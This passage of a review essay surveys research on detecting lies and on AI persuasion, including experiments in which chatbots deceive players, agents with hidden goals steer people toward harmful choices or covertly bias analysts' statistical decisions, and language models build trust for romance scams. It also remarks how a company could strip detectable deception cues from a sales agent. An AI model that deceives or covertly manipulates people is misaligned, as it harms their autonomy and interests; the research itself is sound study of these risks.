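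One study casts some doubt on the usual conclusion that people detect lies mostly through non-behavioural clues. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Students who described one particular lie had mentioned an average of 4.8 behavioural clues and 0.3 others when asked how lies can be detected, but mentioned 3.1 behavioural clues and 1.8 others when describing that lie. They therefore relied on behaviour less than their general beliefs implied, but still more than on other clues. An earlier study using the same procedure had found mostly non-behavioural clues in people's accounts of real lies.

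Behaviour may also matter more when people first suspect a lie than when they discover it. In one survey, 43% of students who explained why they had suspected a lie cited behaviour, compared with 1% of those who explained how they had discovered one. Some researchers concluded that people usually start looking for evidence because of how a liar behaves. But *How People Really Suspect Lies* (2019) re-examines those data and finds that non-behavioural information tended to be the more common source of suspicion too, though behaviour played a larger part in suspicion than in discovery.

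The protection argument therefore holds only in small part. A shifty manner may occasionally prompt someone to check a story she would otherwise have accepted, and she would not get that prompt from a smooth avatar. But she wouldn't get it from a smooth human liar either, and honest speakers seem shifty nearly as often as liars do.

### Context, questions and evidence

Giving judges outside information makes them more accurate in the laboratory, as we would expect if such information exposes lies in everyday life. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), judges who could only watch and listen were right 57% of the time, while judges who also knew something about the context were right 75% of the time. A judge who knows where a theft happened and what was missing, for example, can compare the speaker's story with those facts instead of asking whether the speaker looks guilty. Levine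 calls this the use of content in context. Street notes that the information helped only when the experimenters encouraged judges to attend to it.

A 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues produced a more dramatic result. The judges tried to tell who was lying under three conditions:

| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silent view of the speaker's behaviour | 51% |
| The speaker's incentives and behaviour | 76% |
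| The speaker's incentives only | 97% |

In this experiment, judges who knew what each speaker stood to gain were nearly perfect at telling who was lying, but their accuracy was 21 percentage points lower when they also saw the speaker. They evidently let a useless impression of the speaker override an excellent clue.

The 97% is partly due to the design, because the incentives indicated perfectly who was lying. In a car showroom every salesman earns commission, including the honest ones, so knowing about the commission doesn't tell a customer which salesman to believe. Blair's judges also had an advantage, because the experimenters gave them the relevant facts. These experiments show that people can use good information when they have it, but getting it is usually harder.

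Questioning people can help reveal whether they are lying. Levine, David Clare and colleagues tested this in 2014 with people who had played a trivia game for money and had a chance to cheat. An expert interviewed 33 of them and correctly judged whether each had cheated. Five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them. Students who watched recordings were right 79% of the time for the first set of interviews and 94% for the second. The students were presumably no better at spotting lies than the thousands of people who averaged 54% in other studies, so the questions must have made the difference.

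Such results should be discounted somewhat, because the experts knew the game thoroughly and only had to decide whether the person had cheated. They could also persuade cheats to confess, and once someone confesses, no skill at reading people is needed. Seeking a confession is a legitimate way to discover the truth, though outside the laboratory pressure can also make innocent people confess. According to Sánchez and colleagues' summary of the theory, the wrong kind of questioning can reduce accuracy.

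The airport experiment described earlier is closer to real work. Trained questioners caught about two-thirds of the mock passengers who told false stories. An agent who hears that a passenger studied in Leeds can ask how he got from where he lived to his lectures. An honest passenger knows the answer even if he is nervous, while a liar has to invent one that the agent may be able to check.

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) advises interviewers to investigate before they interview. He says they should ask open questions that don't suggest an answer, check whatever details they can, and revise their opinion as new facts arrive. He also advises them to ignore demeanor altogether, because an honest person may seem deceptive for reasons such as being autistic. Levine himself has no visual memory, so he couldn't vividly describe something he really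 saw.

Vrij and his colleagues instead make lying harder, for example by asking people to tell their story backwards. Vrij, Fisher and Blank pooled experiments on such methods in 2017 and reported 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter critically re-examined that evidence in 2018. The approach depends on liars' behaviour becoming more revealing under strain, so the doubts about cues apply to it too.

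**Holding evidence back.** An interviewer who already has evidence can test someone's honesty by asking questions before revealing it. Suppose a buyer has found an insurance record showing that a car was in a crash. If he shows it to the seller straight away, she can say she was just about to mention it. If he first asks her to describe the car's history, and then whether it has ever needed bodywork, an honest seller will probably mention the crash, while a dishonest one may deny it, not knowing that he has a record that contradicts her.

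Researchers call this the strategic use of evidence. In 2006 Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues trained some police trainees in the method before they interviewed people, some of whom had committed a mock theft. The trained interviewers were right 85% of the time and the untrained ones 56%, although both groups had the same evidence. Courses on behaviour improve accuracy much less. But the method works only if the interviewer has evidence, and a liar who guesses what it is can build a story around it. An honest person may also forget to mention something, so a contradiction is a reason to ask more questions before deciding.

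Learning about common frauds can help people avoid them. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* describes a survey by Junger and colleagues of people who had nearly fallen for a fraud. Knowledge about fraud had saved them about half of the time. Victims said that looking for more information or paying more attention might have prevented the fraud. They gave these explanations in hindsight, but the explanations resemble what people say about lies in general.

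### Protections that work, and what each requires

None of the following depends on reading a face, so an artificial face does not by itself remove any of them.

- Checking the claim against a document, an object or a recording. This requires a claim specific enough to check, access to the evidence and, usually, time.
- Asking somebody else. The other person has to know the facts and must not depend on the speaker for them.
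- Comparing the story with what one already knows. This requires knowledge of the subject, and the discipline to trust that knowledge over a pleasant manner.
- Asking what the speaker stands to gain. The listener has to know the speaker's real incentives, and these help most when only some speakers have a reason to lie.
- Asking questions whose answers can be checked. The speaker must be willing to answer, and the questioner needs enough background to choose good questions.
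- Holding evidence back until the speaker has committed to a story. This requires evidence that the speaker doesn't know about and can't easily guess.
- Learning how common frauds work. Somebody must have described that kind of fraud to the listener before she meets it.
- Putting off the decision. Street recommends admitting uncertainty when there is no good evidence either way. The listener must be able to afford the wait, which is why a dishonest seller says that the offer ends tonight.

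## How well people detect deception by AI

Almost all research on lie detection has used human liars, and an AI system could be harder or easier to catch. It has no nervousness to hide and can easily invent details, but its developers have usually trained it to be honest, so it may lie clumsily when told to. Researchers have only recently begun to test this, and many of their experiments instead measure whether people can tell a machine from a person.

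### Lies from a chatbot that people know is a chatbot

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) turned the lie-detection experiment into a game that visitors played at an Italian science festival. Each game began with a short case file. In one, somebody has used a festival's email account to send the organisers an offensive message, and the suspects are the two chatbots that run the account. The guilty chatbot could lie, while the innocent one had instructions to answer truthfully, and both tried to persuade the player to spare them. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions and read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. They then chose which chatbot to shut off.

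They shut off the deceiver in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. This isn't directly comparable with the 54% for human liars, because picking the liar out of two speakers is easier than judging one speaker alone. A fairer comparison uses d′. The player compares two impressions, each with its own random variation, so the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single impression. For a choice between two, the formula is therefore:

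d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct) = 1.41 × z(0.566) = 1.41 × 0.167 = 0.24

Bond and DePaulo's average d′ for human liars was also 0.24, so people seem to be about as bad at catching a lying chatbot as a lying person. The exact match is partly luck, because with 415 games, the true figure for chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.41.

The two situations also differ in ways that could raise or lower the number. Bond and DePaulo's judges typically heard one statement lasting under a minute, whereas these players asked five or six questions on average. The players also knew that exactly one of the two suspects was a deceiver, which a customer never knows. But the guilty chatbot was allowed to lie, not told to, so some conversations may have contained few lies. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model much less capable than those companies now deploy, and a newer model might lie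 more convincingly.

Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Levine's expert interviewers identified nearly every cheat by questioning people, but they knew the trivia game thoroughly and could press for a confession. The festival players had nothing to check an answer against, and both chatbots had the same knowledge of the case. Players who asked about a concrete detail, such as a timestamp or an access log, won 52.8% of their games, compared with 59.5% for everyone else.

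Players who accused a chatbot outright won 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Candussio and her colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to produce a convincing denial. But chance could explain both this gap and the players' low win rate (46.7%) in a third scenario, where the deceiver was also impersonating a superhero.

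The guilty chatbot did behave differently from the innocent one:

| | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to habits like these. It picked the deceiver in 75.6% of the games held back from the fitting, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98. No player could have used this model, which the researchers call a simple heuristic, because fitting it took hundreds of earlier games in which the deceiver was known. Shutting off whichever chatbot used fewer words, a rule players could have applied, would have won 60.8% of the games.

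So deceptive chatbots may show more signs of lying than human liars do, even though this doesn't help people catch them. Similarly, a computer found differences between real and faked pain that people watching the face missed. The chatbot's lies were probably easier for a computer to detect because the same model played the guilty party in every game, with similar instructions, while human liars each have their own habits. A player who meets the chatbot once can't know that it asks questions back when it is guilty.

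A company that found such a trace in its test conversations could remove it by instructing its sales agent to give full answers and stop asking questions back. Nobody had tried to make the chatbot in this experiment hard to detect.

### Influence that people don't notice

An AI system can also steer people without telling many lies. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

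One group of participants had a neutral agent that tried to help them. A second group had an agent with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. A third group's agent had a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
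| Participants who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Participants who mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Participants who found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Participants who mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The abstract has 35.8% for harmful shifts in purchases with the neutral agent. The gap between the agents is large with either number.)

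Most people whom the agents were steering in a harmful direction thought the agents were helping them. Nobody asked them about hidden motives, so some may have had doubts they didn't mention. But the few who voiced suspicion were nearly always right, and in the purchase scenarios, nobody with a neutral agent voiced any. In the standard lie-detection experiment, by contrast, people know they are looking for lies and accuse many honest speakers. Levine's truth-default theory predicts roughly this difference.

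Overall, the psychological tactics did not make the agent more effective. They may have made it easier to notice, but with fewer than 40 people in each group, the difference between 13% and 29% is only about six people. In the purchase scenarios, the agent with tactics tried to make the participant feel good in 29.8% of its replies and fabricated information in only 3.9%, so even a participant who could spot every invented fact would have had little to object to in most of the conversation.

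The decisions were hypothetical, and people may follow an adviser more readily when they aren't spending their own money. Even the neutral agent left a fair number of participants worse off. But the difference between the neutral agent and the others is too large to dismiss.

In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reported an experiment with 50 professionals who work out cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

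The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible answers, such as whether every farm should count equally or large farms should count for more. They did not know that a coin toss had determined which answer the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

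The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the agent were harmless. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that even analysts who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60% of cases. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none of them suspected the coin.

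The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation. This preference had an effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with 72 points for the effect on the choices of method. But the coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. Apparently the agent influenced the result mostly through earlier technical decisions, so an analyst who was on her guard only when it told her what to recommend would have missed most of its influence.

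It is debatable whether this was deception. The agent had instructions not to misstate the evidence, but the analysts presumably thought its preferences came from the evidence, when they came from a coin flip. In any case, lie detection would have been useless, because an analyst could have checked every factual statement, found each one true, and still ended up on the side assigned by the coin flip.

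The 86% may make the analysts look more gullible than they were. If two methods are equally defensible, an analyst loses little by accepting the one a colleague suggests. The experiment had no human colleague to compare with the agent, and as Wright notes, the participants knew about statistics but not about farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started, but that is a minor worry when the effect is this large.

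People can also be influenced without realising it when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents followed the altered prices as closely as students did. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. With an AI agent, however, a company can give thousands of analysts the same preference at once.

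It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot and found the potential for "severe disempowerment", meaning that the AI had fundamentally compromised someone's independent judgement, in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 of them. Adopting an agent's choice of statistical method is far less extreme and would not have counted.

### Trusting a machine that passes as a person

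In the studies above, people could know they were dealing with software, but the victim of a romance scam is wrong about both who is writing and what that person wants. In these scams, criminals befriend or court people by text for weeks and then push them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% did nothing but make contact and build trust, largely from scripts, work that a language model can do.

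In one study, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language model set up to imitate human texting. They trusted the model significantly more than the human operator, and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

With 22 participants, those percentages amount to about ten people and four, so the true gap may be much smaller or larger. The experiment also doesn't show that people find a machine's lies harder to detect than a person's. Participants may have trusted the model more because it was more attentive or patient, for example. The result does show that a model can win trust over several days without a voice or a face. The researchers also tested several popular automatic filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none, probably because an offer of friendship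 looks harmless.

Victims of these scams text for weeks without seeing a face, so if reading faces gave people much protection from insincerity, we might expect them to insist on a video call. Some do, and the scammers then bring in a stand-in or use deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another's video. A victim can learn from a genuine call that the woman in the photographs exists and is the one talking to him. Artificial faces remove that assurance. But even from a genuine call, he couldn't tell whether she loved him or whether the investment was real, and human stand-ins deceive victims just as well as deepfakes do.

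### Telling artificial voices and faces from real ones

At least until recently, people were considerably better at recognising machines than at recognising lies. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that hold spoken conversations, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Volunteers recorded short conversations with the systems, which were often instructed to play a human role, such as the volunteer's mother or a friend back from holiday. Then 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine.

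No system came close to passing. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, while they took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. To compare this with lie detection, we can treat "machine" as the answer to be detected. Taking the most convincing system, and the language in which listeners wrongly doubted the most real people, gives the lowest estimate:

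d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.30) = 0.50 − (−0.52) = 1.02

The systems remembered the conversation and stayed logical almost as well as people did, so what they said was rarely the problem. Listeners noticed their regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and lack of breaths and "ums". The researchers had even removed some cues that could have helped listeners. They evened out the pauses and left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't interrupt.

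Those judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, and developers have since worked on these faults, for instance by building full-duplex models. A newer system might do much better on the same test. Listeners may improve too, since those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and those least familiar 64.2%.

The researchers also included conversations in which speech software read out a script. These recordings seemed more human than most of the conversational systems, but less human than real people. This is worrying because an impostor who uses voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, can write the script himself. The software then only has to read it convincingly. The avatar company HeyGen says its system can clone a voice from ten seconds of speech.

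HeyGen also tested its artificial faces in *Avatar V* (2026). Three trained annotators watched 18 pairs of videos, each with a real recording of someone and an avatar of the same person. They picked out the real video in 42 of 54 judgments (77.8%), which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

The company stresses that the avatar fooled at least one annotator in 11 of the 18 pairs, but that is only slightly more than the annotators' individual accuracy would predict. If three people are each right 77.8% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will be wrong on 53% of pairs, or between nine and ten out of 18.

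A customer would probably do worse than the annotators, who had training and could compare the avatar with the real person. Even with the annotators' d′, a customer who saw a single video, equally likely to be real or artificial, would be right about 71% of the time at best. Looking for badly synchronised lips might not help, because HeyGen's avatars scored higher than the real recordings on an automatic measure of how well the mouth matches the sound.

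Three annotators employed on a vendor's own test are thin evidence, and Avatar V produces finished videos, not live conversation. Even so, the voice and face results are far above those for lies:

| What people had to tell apart | Result | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A person's lies and truths | 54% correct | 0.24 |
| A deceptive and a truthful chatbot | 56.6% correct | 0.24 |
| A human voice and the most convincing machine voice | 69% of machine clips and at least 70% of human clips correct | at least 1.0 |
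| A real video and an avatar of the same person | 77.8% correct | 1.1 |

The last two figures will probably fall as the software improves, and people will then be easier for impostors to fool. That would be a serious loss, but it would not mean that people had become worse at detecting lies.

### What happens when an artificial face replaces a real one

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) ran the most direct test of the protection argument, with 2,000 people. They kept the speaker and the statement the same and changed only the face. If people detect insincerity by watching faces, they should get worse at it when an avatar hides the speaker.

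The researchers used 160 recordings of people describing someone they knew. Half of the descriptions were truthful. One version showed the original recording in a Microsoft Teams window. In another, Teams had smoothed the speaker's skin, adjusted the lighting and replaced the background. In the third, an animated avatar designed to look like the speaker appeared instead. Each participant judged six clips of about 40 seconds each. All six were the same version in the first experiment and a mix of versions in the second.

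| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All clips of one kind** | | | |
| Judgments that were correct | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Statements judged honest | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Trust in the speaker (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **Mixed clips** | | | |
| Judgments that were correct | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Statements judged honest | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Trust in the speaker (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

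Hiding the face made no detectable difference to accuracy. Averaged over the two experiments, people were right 53.2% of the time with the original face and 53.8% with the avatar. With about 4,000 judgments of each kind, chance could move the gap by about two points in either direction, so hiding the face could still have lowered accuracy by a point or so. But accuracy had little room to fall, because people were only about three points above guessing with the original face.

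The avatars did change which cues people said they used. Participants named up to three things that had most influenced their last judgment. With the original video, 42% named gaze or eye contact, compared with 17% with avatars. With avatars, more people named the speaker's tone of voice (up from 20% to 42%), fluency (33% to 52%) and consistency (16% to 29%). Some of these are better cues than gaze, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest that people could not check a stranger's story about an acquaintance, so even close attention to the content gave them few chances to catch a false statement.

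Participants earned a bonus if they got at least five clips right, and 289 of the 2,000 did. If everyone had the same average accuracy, luck alone would have produced about 270 winners, so there is little sign of a group of experts either.

Participants had less trust in speakers who used avatars, mainly in the experiment that mixed avatars with ordinary faces. In that experiment, they were also less confident in their judgments of avatars. One participant wrote that people who use avatars are generally "social snipers" hiding behind anonymity. However, participants didn't call avatar users liars significantly more often, so they seem to have disliked the avatars without disbelieving what the speakers said.

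If anything, the loss of confidence was a good thing, because people are usually overconfident about these judgments. But it depended on viewers noticing the avatars, and almost all of them did. The avatars were cartoonish figures in a business meeting. Viewers who mistook a photorealistic avatar for ordinary video would presumably not become warier.

The liars in this experiment were also human, and viewers heard their real voices. An AI agent would replace the voice too, which should reduce people's accuracy only slightly, since judges do about as well with a transcript as with a recording. The agent would also choose the words, which may matter more because a language model can keep a false story consistent more easily than a human liar can.

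## Whether a voice, face or body makes an AI more persuasive

Hiding a human speaker behind an avatar makes little difference to how well people detect lies. An avatar could still be more dangerous than a text chatbot if its face and voice make people more willing to do what it recommends. Rosenberg expects an avatar's warm smile to have this effect. To test his claim, researchers need to measure how persuasive AI is in plain text and how much a voice, face or body adds.

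### What AI achieves with text alone

In text, AI already persuades people better than human experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

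Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points on average. Human persuaders did less well:

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

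The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. But a debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers limited one version to the debaters' length and speed. They also gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. The coached debaters tied with this limited version, but the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

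The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, so its manner may have contributed to its persuasiveness. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much.

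*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports an earlier set of experiments, also found that information matters most. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it personal details about the user added less than one percentage point. That is mildly reassuring about another of Rosenberg's worries, an agent's stored knowledge of its user, though these models could not see users' faces.

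The extra information was often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. *How do AI models persuade?*, from AISI, the UK government institute that helped run the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. Telling another model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

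People didn't notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

An AI that persuades people by giving them a lot of information doesn't need to look honest. Being good at reading faces would not protect people from it, because the errors are in its claims. Checking the claims would help, but nobody can look up 37 of them during a 14-minute chat, the typical length in the first experiment.

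Speaking might even weaken an AI persuader. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so an avatar speaking at that speed would need about two minutes to say what a chatbot displays at once. Human persuaders would benefit from speaking, because the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute. The AI's lead over people in text may therefore shrink when both speak.

### Avatars against a text chatbot

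*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared talking avatars with a text chatbot. In the study, 576 Americans saw pairs of equally priced products (fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap), one with less packaging than the other, and picked one from each pair. Most participants then talked with an AI about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes, and everyone chose again.

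Four of the AIs spoke aloud and appeared as a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. A fifth was a text chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The table's middle two columns show the difference from the control group, adjusted for people's starting scores and characteristics.

| | Low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Green attitudes (1 to 7) | Trustworthiness rating (1 to 7) |
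|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 | 5.25 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.22 | 4.71 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 | +0.14 | 4.99 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.06 | 4.62 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | 4.57 |

All four avatars led people to choose more low-packaging products than the text chatbot did. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, because both had an ordinary personality, similar instructions and the same facts. The woman led people to choose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than the chatbot did (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67).

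The effects on attitudes were much weaker. Only the whale significantly improved people's attitudes to green products compared with the control group. None of the agents changed people's support for climate policies or their willingness to donate or share climate information.

The warm smile Rosenberg describes can't explain the result, because the avatars were motionless pictures with a voice. Participants also rated the unnamed woman as hardly more trustworthy than the chatbot, so her advantage probably did not come from seeming more honest.

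It isn't clear what caused the advantage. People in the avatar groups saw a picture, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies instead of typing them, and any of these could have made the difference. For example, people who say aloud that they ought to buy refills may feel more bound by it than people who type it, in which case the picture would be irrelevant.

The chatbot's score is also suspicious, because text had no effect here although it was very persuasive in the political experiments. One likely reason is that the researchers let each agent raise only one comparison about refill packs, and give other figures only when participants asked. This kept the facts equal across the groups, but it took away the main strength of AI in text. The avatars beat this weakened chatbot, but they might not beat one that could make 37 factual claims.

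Participants clicked on pictures of products instead of buying them, and they did so shortly after a conversation about packaging, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Two months later, 287 of them came back, and only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. Some had talked with their assigned agent again in the meantime, so this result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

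### Less favourable comparisons

In other experiments, avatars had less of an advantage. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that text, voice and avatar versions of *Future You*, a system that lets people talk with a simulated older self, had similar effects. They also describe a virtual reality experiment in which embodiment made an agent feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

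That experiment is weaker evidence against avatars than it sounds. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, had 40 people discuss their health with an avatar and 20 with a text chatbot. They predicted that people would choose healthier snacks after talking with an avatar of their own gender, which compares avatars with each other rather than with text. With only 20 people using text, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between text and avatars only if it was nearly 40 percentage points or more.

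Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. If a real human face adds little to a political message, an artificial one may not add much either.

A voice or face may affect what people do more than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Telling a model to give information about an issue had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on people's support for a petition, but about the same effect on whether they signed it. If information influences actions less than attitudes, other features of a conversation could have more influence on actions. That would fit the avatar experiment, where choices changed more consistently than attitudes.

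But AI can also get people to act through text alone. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, raised it by 7 pence.

### How a face or voice might persuade

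*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes two routes to persuasion that psychologists often distinguish. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments. People who are tired, busy or uninterested rely more on superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness. A likeable face should therefore help most with customers who aren't paying much attention. The number of arguments is also a superficial cue in this theory, so an AI that makes many claims may impress people who don't evaluate them.

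**Social presence.** People may take an agent more seriously if they feel somebody is there with them. Lim and colleagues found that avatars in virtual reality created a stronger sense of presence than text. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a virtual agent's presence affected how people processed a message about blood pressure and strengthened their intention to get tested.

Making an agent feel more present can also have drawbacks. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (Cheng, Bloch and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked with an invisible agent. Its voice sometimes came from a particular spot in the room, and it sometimes made everyday noises such as typing. Both features made the agent feel more present, but the noises also made it seem less attentive and harder to understand. The researchers did not measure persuasion.

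**Liking and trust.** According to one model that Vonschallen and colleagues discuss, people comply with robots more when they like and trust them. The avatar experiment gives this mixed support. Participants found the whale the most credible agent, and its credibility statistically accounted for about a quarter of its advantage over the chatbot. But they found the Thunberg avatar, which changed choices the most, barely more credible than the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have rated the whale highly because it had already persuaded them.

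**Mimicry.** A body lets an agent mimic people's movements, which a text chatbot can't do. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, which Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite, a virtual agent was more persuasive when it copied people's head movements, which they generally didn't notice. This supports the part of Rosenberg's argument about agents that watch their users and adapt. Mimicry also doesn't require the agent to display emotion.

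An avatar may leave people less time to think of counter-arguments than text does, because listeners have to keep up or interrupt, whereas readers can stop and reread a doubtful sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have had a similar effect in text. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of the human persuaders. The avatar experiment did not measure how many objections people thought of, so this explanation is a guess.

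### Physical robots

A robot seems to be more persuasive when it is in the same room as the person it is talking to. In 2015 Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots or animated characters on a screen. People generally responded better to robots that were physically present, and found them more persuasive. They responded about equally to robots and animated characters when both were on a screen, which suggests that the advantage comes from sharing a space with the robot.

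Some people will also obey a robot when they would rather not. In a 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba, a small humanoid robot told participants to keep renaming computer files by hand, and nearly half continued for the full 80 minutes. A larger share finished when a human experimenter gave the instructions.

The most alarming results concern overtrust, or relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed an emergency guide robot, although half had just seen it make mistakes while guiding them to a meeting room. They may have assumed that researchers wouldn't let them get hurt, so people in a real fire might be warier. The robot's apparent job was enough to make people trust it, even without a human face or friendly manner.

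Evidence from conversational robots in everyday settings is more limited. *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes a robot in a refrigerator that recommended healthy snacks. The 13 people who received its recommendations chose a healthy snack 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the eight people in a control group. Chance could easily explain this difference, because the groups were small and choices varied widely from person to person. The researchers also found that people followed the robot's recommendations more often than they would have by chance, and attributed this to its persuasive messages. A loudspeaker could have delivered the same messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a body made the robot more persuasive.

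### How much of this happens in ordinary life

Even a very persuasive AI has little influence on a subject that people seldom discuss with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers set the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks later, a separate group that had used the unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

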